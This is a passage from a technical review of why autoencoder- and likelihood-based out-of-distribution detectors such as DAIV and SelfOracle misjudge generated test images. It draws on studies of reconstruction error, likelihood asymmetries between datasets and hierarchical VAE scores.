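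The simulations also favoured a detector of unfamiliar images because unfamiliar weather caused the dangerous situations. Stocco and colleagues were surprised that SelfOracle's warnings were almost as good several seconds before a crash as just before it. They note that the tracks contained many anomalous features throughout, which may explain the result.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the main criticism of SelfOracle, which is that it shares only a training set with the driving network and has no information about that network's internal workings. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a case where this matters. A monitor that measured how unusual the front-camera features were predicted planning failures no better than chance (AUROC 0.500), while one that learned from the planner's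 internal representation predicted them well. That study did not test SelfOracle, but it shows that unusual images and failures can be unrelated.

Riccio and Tonella adapted SelfOracle to individual test images, which do not form a sequence it could average over. They set the false-alarm rate to 0.01% because nearly all the images in the original test sets are nominal by construction. This is a hundred times lower than the 1% rate in the driving study, where Stocco and colleagues found that lower rates made the predictor useless. Even at 0.01%, SelfOracle rejected 99% of the house-number images from DeepJanus, which were black-and-white drawings quite unlike the colour photographs in SVHN.

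### DAIV's results in 2021

Dola and colleagues tested DAIV under the conditions most favorable to it. The nominal images were fairly simple, and the anomalous images looked very different from them. The researchers avoided CIFAR-10 as nominal data because generative models trained on it are known to be weak.

| Nominal data | Anomalous dataset | F-measure | Nominal images wrongly rejected | Anomalous images wrongly accepted |
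|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.99 | 0.3% | 1.42% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 2.4% | 6.19% |

The test sets in the second row contain 26,032 house numbers and 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. DAIV therefore wrongly rejected about 625 house numbers and wrongly accepted about 619 photographs, so its precision and recall are both about 0.94.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The paper describes no separate images for choosing the threshold, so the F-measure appears to be the highest that any threshold could reach on the evaluation images. For SVHN, the researchers also tried several VAE designs and kept the one with the highest F-measure.

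They then used DAIV to judge images from three test generators. The average rejection rate of 42% conceals a wide range:

- DAIV rejected more than 90% of the MNIST images that DeepXplore made by adding a patch of random pixels, but less than 1% of those in which it changed random squares.
- When DeepXplore altered the lighting of MNIST digits, DAIV rejected 94% of the images for one classifier, 63% for another and less than 1% for the other two. The tool adjusts its images to the classifier that it is trying to fool, so the same alteration can produce very different images.
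- DAIV rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's images for three MNIST classifiers, less than 1% for the fourth, and between 9% and 20% for the SVHN classifiers.
- DAIV rejected every image from DeepConcolic, which combines symbolic reasoning about a network with runs on concrete inputs.

Dola and colleagues also used the score to guide test generation. DeepXplore changes an image step by step to meet objectives such as making the classifier err, and they added reconstruction fidelity to those objectives. From the same 200 seeds, the modified tool produced 29, 54, 56 and 52 accepted images for the four MNIST classifiers, while the original produced 1, 3, 3 and 29. The average time to produce an accepted image fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

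The same VAE both guided the search and judged the results, so the experiment shows that a generator can learn to satisfy DAIV, not that people would find the extra images valid. A search that raises the VAE's score may even find images that the VAE mistakenly scores as valid.

### A different generative model gives different verdicts

Dola and colleagues repeated the test with PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. It calculates the density of the whole image directly, without using a code or rebuilding the image. They set its threshold with the same anomalous datasets.

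PixelCNN++ separated the datasets about as well as the VAE did. Its F-measure was 0.99 on MNIST and 0.92 on SVHN, though it wrongly accepted 10.66% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. But the two models differed considerably on the generated images. PixelCNN++ rejected all of the MNIST images and more than 60% of the SVHN images that DLFuzz generated, but a smaller share of DeepXplore's images than the VAE did. Both models rejected every image from DeepConcolic.

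Riccio and Tonella's later experiment included DLFuzz and MNIST too, with new images and newly trained VAEs. The four checks had widely varying rejection rates:

| Check | Study | DLFuzz's MNIST images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | Dola and colleagues | 100% |
| DAIV | Dola and colleagues | 36% to 46% for three classifiers, under 1% for the fourth |
| DAIV | Riccio and Tonella | 63% |
| SelfOracle | Riccio and Tonella | 15% |

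The last two rows refer to the same 100 images. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two assessors agreed on nearly all of these images and judged every image they agreed on to be valid. If Dola and colleagues' images were similar, all of PixelCNN++'s rejections were wrong by the human standard. The rejected images may still have been out of distribution, since DLFuzz adds faint noise that never occurs in MNIST's black backgrounds. A model that predicts each pixel with near certainty would assign a very low density to that noise.

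Clothing differs from digits in so many ways that models sensitive to different properties can all separate the two, so an F-measure of 0.99 is weak evidence of how a validator will treat altered digits. The 42% average is an estimate of how many images one VAE rejects at one threshold, and another model could have produced a very different number. Dola and colleagues themselves conclude that the number of invalid tests is sensitive to the generative model. Dola's 2023 dissertation, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, repeats these results unchanged, but a later tool in the dissertation, which measures how varied a set of tests is, filters its inputs with a different OOD detector.

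## Why autoencoders reconstruct images unlike their training data

DAIV and SelfOracle can reject an unfamiliar image only if their VAEs reconstruct it badly. Training does not ensure that they will, and even a very simple autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs far from all of its training data.

### Linear autoencoders

Suppose that each input is a pair of numbers, and that all the training points lie on the diagonal line between (−1, −1) and (1, 1). A linear autoencoder with a one-number code can store the average of the two numbers, $m$, and decode it as $(m, m)$. It then rebuilds every training point exactly. It treats other points very differently:

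| Input | Code | Rebuilt as | Mean squared error | Distance to nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (100, 100) | 100 | (100, 100) | 0 | 140 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1.4 |

This error depends on a point's distance from the line, not from the training points, so a validator based on it would accept (100, 100) and reject (1, −1), although (1, −1) is a hundred times closer to the training data.

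Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that every linear autoencoder has this weakness, building on a 1988 result by Bourlard and Kamp. The proof starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the $d$ directions in which the training data vary most. Subtract the average training image from every image, write each image as a row of numbers, and let the columns of a matrix $V$ be the $d$ directions. The directions are at right angles to each other and have length one, so $V^TV = I$, the identity matrix. PCA encodes an image $x$ as $xV$ and rebuilds it as $xVV^T$. Now choose any list $c$ of $d$ numbers and construct the image $a = cV^T$. Its reconstruction is

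$$aVV^T = c(V^TV)V^T = cV^T = a$$

so its error is zero. The numbers in $c$ can be as large as we like, so $a$ can be any distance from every training image.

A linear autoencoder trained to its optimum gives the same reconstructions as PCA. Its encoder is $VC$ and its decoder is $C^{-1}V^T$ for some invertible matrix $C$, so $C$ and $C^{-1}$ cancel in the reconstruction.

Pixels have a limited range, so no real image can be arbitrarily far from the training set, but the result still matters within that range. If a linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs a 4 and a 7, it also perfectly reconstructs the average of the two images, an overlay of both digits that nobody could label with confidence.

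### Extrapolation and interpolation in non-linear networks

Practical autoencoders apply a non-linear function after most layers, most commonly the ReLU, which outputs positive inputs unchanged and zero otherwise. In the diagonal example, the encoder could output $\max(0, m+1)$ and the decoder could subtract 1. This network still rebuilds (100, 100) perfectly, but it rebuilds (−100, −100) as (−1, −1), an error of 9,801, because the ReLU outputs zero. The non-linearity therefore stops the extrapolation in only one direction.

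Bouman and Heskes argue that larger ReLU networks behave similarly. At the edge of the training data, only a few units have a non-zero output, and further out no more units switch on or off. The network therefore acts as a linear function there and may reconstruct some distant points well. They tested this with 100 random points from a single cluster in the plane. Well outside the cluster, the trained network reconstructed one area almost perfectly, with lower errors than in much of the cluster itself. Points scattered around a parabola gave similar results. Sigmoid units, which level off for both large and small inputs, extrapolated much less, but they are hard to train in deep networks.

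An autoencoder can reconstruct points between two clusters of training data with low error, even when it uses sigmoid units. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) illustrates why with an autoencoder that encodes each input as a single number. As that number changes smoothly, the decoder's output traces a continuous curve. To reach both clusters, the curve must cross the gap between them, so the network reconstructs points in the gap with smaller errors than some training points.

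Autoencoders can also rebuild new combinations of familiar parts. Yoon and colleagues trained one on all ten MNIST digits, then tested it on digits with the top or bottom half blacked out and on "chimeras", which joined the top of one digit to the bottom of another. The AUROC was 0.523 for the half digits, barely better than chance, and 0.761 for the chimeras. Yet the same autoencoder separated digits from Fashion-MNIST's clothing almost perfectly, as DAIV did.

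Bouman and Heskes looked directly for images that an autoencoder wrongly rebuilds well. They trained a convolutional autoencoder on MNIST's 4s, 5s and 7s, with only two numbers in the code, so that they could search the whole latent space on a grid:

1. They decoded each point on the grid into an image.
2. They passed that image through the autoencoder and measured its reconstruction error.
3. They looked for points with a low error that were far from the codes of the training images.

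One such point, near (−4.2, −5.2), decoded into an image that shares some features with the training digits but does not look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error of any training image was 8.47. In a second network, trained on 0s and 1s, a point between the two classes decoded into a mixture of both digits. Its error was 0.022, while the lowest training error was 1.61. The paper defines the error as a mean squared difference, which can't exceed 1 for pixels between 0 and 1, so these figures are probably on another scale, such as a sum over pixels. Still, the lowest training error was about 600 times the decoded image's error in the first network and about 70 times in the second.

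The search favoured this outcome because an autoencoder is most likely to rebuild its own decoder's outputs well. An autoencoder with a two-number code also rebuilds real digits poorly. The experiment proves that such images exist, but it doesn't show that a validator would often encounter them. Test input generators such as Sinvad may be more likely than a camera to produce them, because they also create images with a decoder.

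Good reconstruction outside the training data is sometimes desirable. In the second network, an area at the edge of the 1s with few training images decoded into 1s drawn at an unusual slant, which a person would accept. A validator needs its autoencoder to generalise to images like these and not to mixtures of digits, but the reconstruction error does not distinguish between the two.

The effect also varied with the random seed and the choice of digits, and Bouman and Heskes sometimes could not easily find any such area. In some runs, the areas disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. A developer with only nominal data therefore cannot tell whether a particular network will fail.

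### Do variational autoencoders have the same problem?

Bouman and Heskes tested plain autoencoders, whereas DAIV and SelfOracle use variational ones. The noise and the Kullback–Leibler term in a VAE's training might prevent the problem, so the results may not apply to VAEs.

Yoon and colleagues note that a linear VAE is equivalent to probabilistic PCA, a version of PCA that models the data as a normal distribution. Its reconstructions shrink slightly towards the average. In the diagonal example, if the decoder's variance $\tau^2$ is a hundredth of the data's variance along the line, the shrinkage is 1%. The VAE then reconstructs (100, 100) as (99, 99), with a mean squared error of 1. The point (1, −1) has the same error, so the reconstruction score doesn't distinguish the two points, even though (100, 100) is a hundred times further from the average.

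The VAE's full training objective separates the two points. For (100, 100), the Kullback–Leibler term is about 99 times as large as the penalty for pixel error, because the code is far from the centre of the latent space. For (1, −1), the Kullback–Leibler term is close to zero. DAIV's fidelity and SelfOracle's error omit this term.

Experiments with non-linear VAEs suggest that the added noise and the Kullback–Leibler term help somewhat but don't solve the problem. Yoon and colleagues left out one MNIST digit at a time during training and tested whether the network reconstructed that digit with larger errors. The average AUROC was 0.677 for a plain autoencoder and 0.839 for a VAE with the same layers. For the digit 1, the AUROCs were 0.131 and 0.391, so both networks usually reconstructed the unfamiliar 1s better than the familiar digits. An and Cho had found the same weakness. Cai, Chen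 and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, compared plain autoencoders and VAEs with 16-dimensional codes on four sets of medical scans. On three of the sets, their AUROCs differed by less than 0.01, and on the fourth the plain autoencoder was ahead by 0.02.

### Code size and varied data

A smaller code limits what an autoencoder can rebuild. In the linear case, the inputs rebuilt without error form a space with as many dimensions as the code has numbers. In the diagonal example, a second number in the code would let the network rebuild every point in the plane, including (1, −1). But if the code is too small to describe the differences between nominal images, the network rebuilds those badly too.

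Cai and colleagues measured this trade-off by training autoencoders on scans of healthy people and testing whether scans showing disease had larger reconstruction errors. All the images were 64 × 64 pixels. The table gives the AUROC for selected code sizes.

| Numbers in the code | RSNA (chest X-rays) | VinDr-CXR (chest X-rays) | Brain Tumor (MRI) | BraTS2021 (MRI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |
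| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |

The best code size was 4 for both X-ray sets, but 32 and 16 for the MRI sets. Cai and colleagues explain that healthy MRI slices vary more, so the network needs a larger code to describe them. Too large a code reduced performance considerably on the X-rays and slightly on the MRI scans. Yoon and colleagues found a much sharper peak when they left the digit 9 out of MNIST. The AUROC was 0.825 with 8 numbers in the code, but 0.614 with 16 and 0.525 with 32.

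These results suggest that varied photographs are a particularly hard case. Describing a thousand kinds of object takes a much larger code than describing digits, and a larger code also lets the network rebuild more images of other kinds, especially those that share edges and textures with the nominal ones. With a small code, the network would rebuild nominal photographs poorly, so the threshold would have to allow large errors, and many simple images of other kinds would have errors below it. This is an inference from small images, since neither study varied the code size on full-size photographs.

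Choosing the size is also a problem in practice. Cai and colleagues chose the sizes that gave the best test results, which they acknowledge is undesirable. The developer of a validator does not have a representative set of invalid images to test on.

### The identity shortcut

Several researchers, including You and colleagues in 2022, have blamed such failures on an "identical shortcut", in which the network learns to copy any input to its output. It would then reconstruct every image without error, so the validator would detect no out-of-distribution images.

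Cai and colleagues reply that a small enough code rules out copying. They consider the layers just before and after the code, which have $D$ numbers each. Two weight matrices connect these layers through a code of $d$ numbers, and copying requires the product of the matrices to be the $D \times D$ identity matrix. This gives $D^2$ equations in $2Dd$ unknown weights, so they conclude that there is no solution if $d < D/2$. Counting equations doesn't prove this rigorously, but the conclusion is correct. Copying is impossible for any $d < D$, because the product of the two matrices has rank at most $d$ and the identity matrix has rank $D$.

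However, an autoencoder can accurately reconstruct inputs unlike its training data even if it can't copy every input. The linear autoencoder in the diagonal example can't reconstruct (1, −1), but it perfectly reconstructs (100, 100). Bouman and Heskes used a two-number code in their MNIST experiment to show that anomalies can have low reconstruction errors without this copying. Cai and colleagues agree that a network with a small code still reconstructs some abnormal regions, and they attribute this to its ability to generalise.

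They also say that an ideal code would contain all the information in a normal image and nothing about the abnormality. They assume that an abnormal scan is a healthy scan with a lesion added, so the ideal network would remove the lesion. This assumption suits medical images better than generated tests. For example, the patchwork of textures that DAIV and SelfOracle accepted is not a nominal photograph with a defect added, so there is no nominal version for the network to return.

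### Penalising good reconstruction away from the training data

If autoencoders fail because training never penalises good reconstruction of other images, adding such a penalty should help. Yoon and colleagues tested this with the normalized autoencoder, which turns the reconstruction error $\ell(x)$ into a probability density over all possible images:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-\ell(x)/T}}{\Omega}, \qquad \Omega = \int e^{-\ell(x)/T}\,dx$$

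Here $T$ is a constant that sets the scale, and $\Omega$ makes the total probability equal to one. Training maximises the density of the training images by minimising the average of $\ell(x)/T$ over those images, plus $\log\Omega$. If the network also reconstructs many other images well, $\Omega$ is large, so the $\log\Omega$ term provides the missing penalty.

It is impractical to calculate $\Omega$ directly, so training uses samples instead:

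1. The developer trains an ordinary autoencoder.
2. A random search through the latent space finds codes that decode into images the autoencoder rebuilds well.
3. A second random search starts from those images and adjusts their pixels to find others with low errors.
4. A training step lowers the error on the training images and raises it on the images from the search.
5. The program repeats the searches and the training step. Once the images from the search have the same distribution as the training images, the two effects cancel.

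The table compares three networks with the same layers, all trained on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Each figure is the AUROC for using reconstruction error to separate those photographs from another kind of image.

| Other images | Plain autoencoder | VAE | Normalized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.966 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.994 |
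| SVHN | 0.102 | 0.132 | 0.985 |
| CelebA | 0.325 | 0.501 | 0.949 |
| Random noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The VAE's reconstruction errors separated ImageNet from CelebA no better than chance, and these were the two datasets Riccio and Tonella used to set DAIV's threshold. The VAE also reconstructed plain grey images better than photographs in about 97% of comparisons. The penalty corrected both failures. On MNIST, it raised the average AUROC for left-out digits from 0.677 to 0.955, and the AUROC for half digits from 0.523 to 0.999.

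A variation of the method further supports the diagnosis. When the search for images that the autoencoder reconstructs well started from training images, with all other search settings unchanged, the average AUROC for left-out digits was 0.679, practically the same as with no penalty. Such a search tends to stay close to the training data, so the penalty evidently has to apply to images further away.

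The method's success depended on details such as restricting codes to the surface of a sphere. Without that restriction, the AUROC for the left-out 9 fell from 0.957 to 0.662 in one set of runs. The ImageNet test also used small images, with about a fiftieth as many pixel values as most ImageNet classifiers take.

*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) reports a similar failure in particle physics and a more stable remedy. The collaboration trained autoencoders on simulated jets, which are sprays of particles, from top quarks in order to detect jets that contain hypothetical dark matter particles. Each jet was described by eight measurements instead of pixels. The plain autoencoder's AUROC was close to 0.5, and Eble's *Unsupervised tagging of semivisible jets with normalized autoencoders in CMS* gives values such as 0.477 and 0.510, averaged over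 ten trainings. Cutting the code from six numbers to two made no difference, so a small code does not always prevent this failure. Detection improved early in training and then worsened as the network became better at rebuilding ordinary jets.

Training the normalized autoencoder on these data eventually broke down because its objective could fall indefinitely as the errors on the sampled jets grew. Modifying the objective made training stable, but after about 4,000 passes through the data, detection began to worsen and the objective did not reflect this. The network had started to reconstruct inputs from a region larger than the one its training data occupied.

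The CMS Collaboration therefore trained the network to minimise the Wasserstein distance between the real jets and the sampled ones. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other, so it rises if the network rebuilds jets well in a region with no training data. The new version trained stably and detected the hypothetical jets at least as well as the normalized autoencoder, and retraining it from different random starts changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. It performed equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so the network did not need a small code when it was penalised for good reconstruction outside the training data.

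It is unclear whether this version would work on photographs. The error in estimating a Wasserstein distance from $n$ samples can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of measurements. At that rate, halving the error would take 256 times as many samples for eight measurements, and $2^{3072}$ times as many for a 32 × 32 colour image. The CMS Collaboration suggested an approximation that avoids this problem by averaging distances along single directions, but did not test it on images.

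## Low-level features shared by nominal and anomalous images

An autoencoder can reconstruct images unlike its training data, and is more likely to do so when they share low-level features with that data. Riccio and Tonella argue that the validators failed on ImageNet because the VAEs learned a huge number of low-level features from its photographs and could use them to reconstruct almost any image, including celebrities' faces and the patchwork that nobody could label.

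Small patches of an image contain low-level features such as edges and textures, but what the image shows depends on how thousands of these patches fit together. In patches eight pixels wide, the skin of a face and the dough of a pizza can look the same.

### How to measure feature-richness

Riccio and Tonella attribute ImageNet's richness to the variety and high resolution of its photographs. They do not measure this richness, though there are at least two ways to do so.

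*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes how researchers have used compressed size to estimate an image's complexity. A program compresses the image and divides the size of the compressed file, in bits, by the number of pixel values. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values of 8 bits each. If it compresses to 1,200 bytes, or 9,600 bits, its complexity is 9,600 / 3,072, or about 3.1 bits per value. Complexity is close to 0 for a plain grey square and close to 8 for random static.

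Compressed size is measured one image at a time, so it can miss what Riccio and Tonella mean by richness. Images of static have the largest possible compressed size, but a dataset of them would not be feature-rich. A thousand near-copies of one busy photograph would not be a feature-rich dataset either, even though each image would have a large compressed size.

The other measurement covers the whole dataset. A program cuts every image into small patches, runs principal component analysis on them, and counts the components needed to describe the patches to a chosen accuracy. A dataset with few kinds of patch needs few components. The count depends on the patch size and the accuracy, so both must stay fixed when comparing datasets.

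### Rebuilding an image from patches

A strip of four pixels shows why the number of directions matters. Any such strip is a weighted sum of four patterns: flat (1, 1, 1, 1), a step (1, 1, −1, −1), a bar (1, −1, −1, 1) and fine stripes (1, −1, 1, −1). The strip (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4), for example, is 0.5 of the flat pattern, 0.2 of the step, 0.15 of the bar and 0.05 of the stripes. An autoencoder that has learned only some of the patterns keeps those weights and loses the rest:

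| Patterns learned | Rebuilt strip | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, step | (0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.025 |
| Flat, step, bar | (0.85, 0.55, 0.15, 0.45) | 0.0025 |
| All four | (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4) | 0 |

If every strip in the training images is flat or has a single step in the middle, the autoencoder needs to learn only those two patterns. It then reconstructs bars and stripes badly, and a validator can use that error to detect them. Photographs of a thousand kinds of object contain all four patterns (flat, step, bar and stripes), and an autoencoder that has learned all four reconstructs every possible strip, whatever image it came from.

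The arrangement of the strips doesn't affect the error either if the autoencoder handles each strip separately, because the error of the whole image is then the average of the strips' errors. Cutting a photograph of a pizza into strips and shuffling them destroys its meaning but leaves the error unchanged. The patchwork is a similar case.

A real VAE has one code for the whole image, and a small code cannot hold four weights per strip. The network must then rely on regularities across the picture, such as the usual position of the eyes in a face, and shuffling would raise the error. Riccio and Tonella describe their ImageNet network only as similar to the one for SVHN, with more layers and nodes, so it is unclear how closely the strip example fits it.

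### Models that rate house numbers above photographs

Evidence that generative models depend on low-level properties predates the use of both validators on ImageNet. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of model on one image collection and compared the likelihoods each model assigned to that collection and to another. Most of their experiments used Glow, a reversible network that computes the density of an image exactly.

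They report likelihood in bits per dimension, the number of bits per pixel value that an ideal compression scheme based on the model would need. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Glow's training data | Test images from the same collection | Images from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

The model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to those, by 1.075 bits per pixel value, or about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of scores was shifted, so a few unusual images do not explain the result.

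The effect did not occur when a model was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. However, a model trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet's test images, though the difference was modest for the two CIFAR datasets. A model trained on CelebA also gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CelebA. VAEs and PixelCNN, the forerunner of PixelCNN++, behaved like Glow on the two pairs in the table.

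Nalisnick and colleagues found that averaging five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because the gap was present throughout. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

### The explanation from mean and variance

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the gap by the spread of the pixel values. As a one-dimensional example, suppose two collections of numbers both have mean 0, but one has standard deviation 1 and the other 0.5. A separate normal distribution fits each collection perfectly. The table gives the average log density that each distribution assigns to each collection.

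| Model | Narrow collection | Wide collection |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the wide collection | −1.04 | −1.42 |
| Fitted to the narrow collection | −0.73 | −2.23 |

The model fitted to the wide collection of numbers gives the narrow collection a higher density than it gives its own data, because the narrow collection lies entirely near the peak of the model's curve. The model fitted to the narrow collection gives the wide collection a lower density than it gives its own data. This happens even when both models fit their data correctly.

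For images, the argument has three steps:

1. Approximate the model's log density near the average image by a quadratic function.
2. Assume that the two collections have the same average image, so that the linear terms cancel.
3. Compare the averages of what remains:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{H\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

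Here $p^*$ is the training distribution, $q$ is the other distribution, $\Sigma_{p^*}$ and $\Sigma_q$ are their covariance matrices, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the log density at the average image, which measure how sharply the log density curves there. If it curves downwards in every direction, a dataset with less variance than the training data gets a higher average likelihood.

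Nalisnick and colleagues then put the measured variances into the formula. Summed over all pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. SVHN's variance is smaller in every channel, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the network has learned. They write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. ImageNet had the highest variance of the colour datasets they compared, which fits the high likelihoods that the model trained on ImageNet gave the others.

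They also tested the explanation by moving images' pixel values closer to mid-grey, which reduces the variance without changing what the images show. The likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose.

The derivation covers only a restricted version of Glow in which the network stretches every part of the image space by the same amount. The quadratic approximation is accurate only near the average image, and Nalisnick and colleagues call it crude. The averages are also only roughly equal, differing by up to 38 on a scale of 0 to 255.

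The greying result carries over to reconstruction error, at least for a linear autoencoder. Such a network loses some directions of variation, and its error is the squared size of the image's deviation from the average image in those directions. Moving every pixel halfway to its average value halves this deviation and so divides the error by four. A faded copy of any image therefore has a lower reconstruction error than the original, just as it has a higher likelihood under Glow.

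### DAIV's datasets

Dola and colleagues chose MNIST and SVHN as nominal data because of this asymmetry. They warn that a threshold is hard to choose when a model gives high densities to unfamiliar images.

DAIV used the same two pairs of datasets as the table of Glow's results, but with the training and test datasets swapped. It trained on digits and rejected clothing, and it trained on house numbers and rejected CIFAR-10's photographs. The failure occurs in models trained on clothing and tested on digits, or trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. DAIV's choice of direction was reasonable for a study of test generators, but it means that the F-measures of 0.99 and 0.94 come from the easy direction of each pair.

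Riccio and Tonella used the method in the hard direction, with ImageNet as the nominal data. Dola and colleagues had not recommended this, and the 2018 results gave reason to expect that it would work poorly.

### How low-level features dominate the likelihood

The variance explanation treats an image as a list of pixel values. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) instead examines the internal codes of hierarchical VAEs, which have several codes rather than one. The encoder computes the first code, $z_1$, from the image, the second, $z_2$, from $z_1$, and so on. The decoder works from the highest code down to the image. The lowest code tends to hold local detail, and the highest tends to hold more general properties.

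They present three kinds of evidence that the low-level part is both common to different datasets and dominant in the score.

In the first experiment, Havtorn and colleagues trained one hierarchical VAE on Fashion-MNIST and another on MNIST, gave both the same images, and measured the correlation between the two encoders' representations at each layer. The correlation was strong in the early layers and fell in the later ones. A network trained only on clothing therefore extracts much the same low-level features from a digit as a network trained only on digits.

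In the second experiment, the VAE trained on clothing rebuilt MNIST digits about as well as clothing. Havtorn and colleagues then kept only the encoder's higher codes and had the model fill in the lower ones with likely values given the higher ones. The more layers the model filled in, the more the rebuilt digits looked like clothing, while real clothing lost only some details. In a similar test on CelebA, the model rebuilt a face in sunglasses first with ordinary glasses and then with none, since most training faces have no glasses.

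The third argument is that the largest code contributes most to the Kullback–Leibler part of the likelihood bound, because that part is a sum over the numbers in the codes. In the model for small grey images, the lowest code has 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 numbers and the two higher codes have 16 and 8, so an unusual value in the highest code barely changes the total. Havtorn and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for this, but it assumes a decoder without randomness and layers whose derivatives follow a normal distribution.

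They conclude that unfamiliar images can be in distribution in their low-level features but out of distribution in their meaning. This is close to Riccio and Tonella's explanation, with direct measurements to support it.

### A score that discounts low-level features

If low-level features hide the difference, subtracting their contribution should reveal it. Havtorn and colleagues' score does this in four steps:

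1. Encode the image and compute the ordinary evidence lower bound, $\mathcal{L}$, with all the codes from the encoder.
2. Keep the encoder's codes above layer $k$, and draw the lower ones from the distribution that the model predicts from the higher ones.
3. Compute a second lower bound, $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$, with these codes.
4. Subtract it from the first: $LLR^{>k}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x)$.

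A large difference means that the high-level codes were not enough to predict the image's details, so the image may be OOD. Both bounds contain the log density of the image, $\log p_\theta(x)$, which cancels in the subtraction, so the difference depends only on the codes.

The averages for the model trained on Fashion-MNIST, in bits per dimension, show the effect:

| Images | Ordinary bound | Bound without the encoder's lowest code | Difference |
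|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.056 |
| MNIST | 0.317 | 0.601 | 0.284 |

The ordinary bound favours the unfamiliar digits. The difference is five times as large for digits as for clothing.

Havtorn and colleagues tested the score on several pairs of datasets. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Nominal data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary bound | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.268 | 0.986 |
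| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten Japanese characters | 0.690 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.083 | 0.811 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.939 |

The score fixed the failures and lowered results only slightly in the last two rows, which are DAIV's own pairs. A larger model with ten layers of codes raised the CIFAR-10 result to 0.891. The subtraction matters, since $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ alone reached only 0.693 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

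This is strong evidence for the diagnosis, because Havtorn and colleagues changed only the score, not the trained model. Their numbers are somewhat optimistic for two reasons. They reported the value of $k$ that gave the highest AUROC for each unfamiliar dataset, which a developer could not know in advance, and they tested only images of 28 × 28 and 32 × 32 pixels. For practical use, they suggest trying every $k$ on an image and using the one whose score differs most from the nominal scores.

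They expect the score to fail when unfamiliar images differ from the training data only in low-level properties. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the validator is for. A tester who wants to keep a readable digit on a slightly grey background would want the validator to ignore the grey.

In *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested the same score in models with differently sized layers. They kept the total size of the three codes fixed and made each code $r$ times as large as the one below it, with $r$ set to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Dwyer also helped design DAIV.

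The best ratio of each code's size to that of the code below it was 0.75 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.5 for MNIST and 0.25 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 model's codes therefore had 170, 43 and 11 numbers. For each nominal dataset, the same ratio was best for nearly all the unfamiliar datasets. With CIFAR-10 as nominal data and CelebA as the unfamiliar images, models with shrinking codes detected the unfamiliar images far better than models with codes of equal or growing size. When the ratio was 0.1, the highest code held too little information and detection was worst. On CIFAR-10, raising the ratio above 0.25 put more information about the image into the highest code but made detection worse.

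Williamson and colleagues also offer a proof that a best ratio exists, but it overlooks the possibility that the best ratio is zero, which would make the model an ordinary VAE with one code. Their experiments are more informative, showing that Havtorn and colleagues' score depends on a design choice that differs between datasets, and that a developer needs some anomalous images to make that choice. The experiments did not include ImageNet as a nominal dataset.

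### The complexity account

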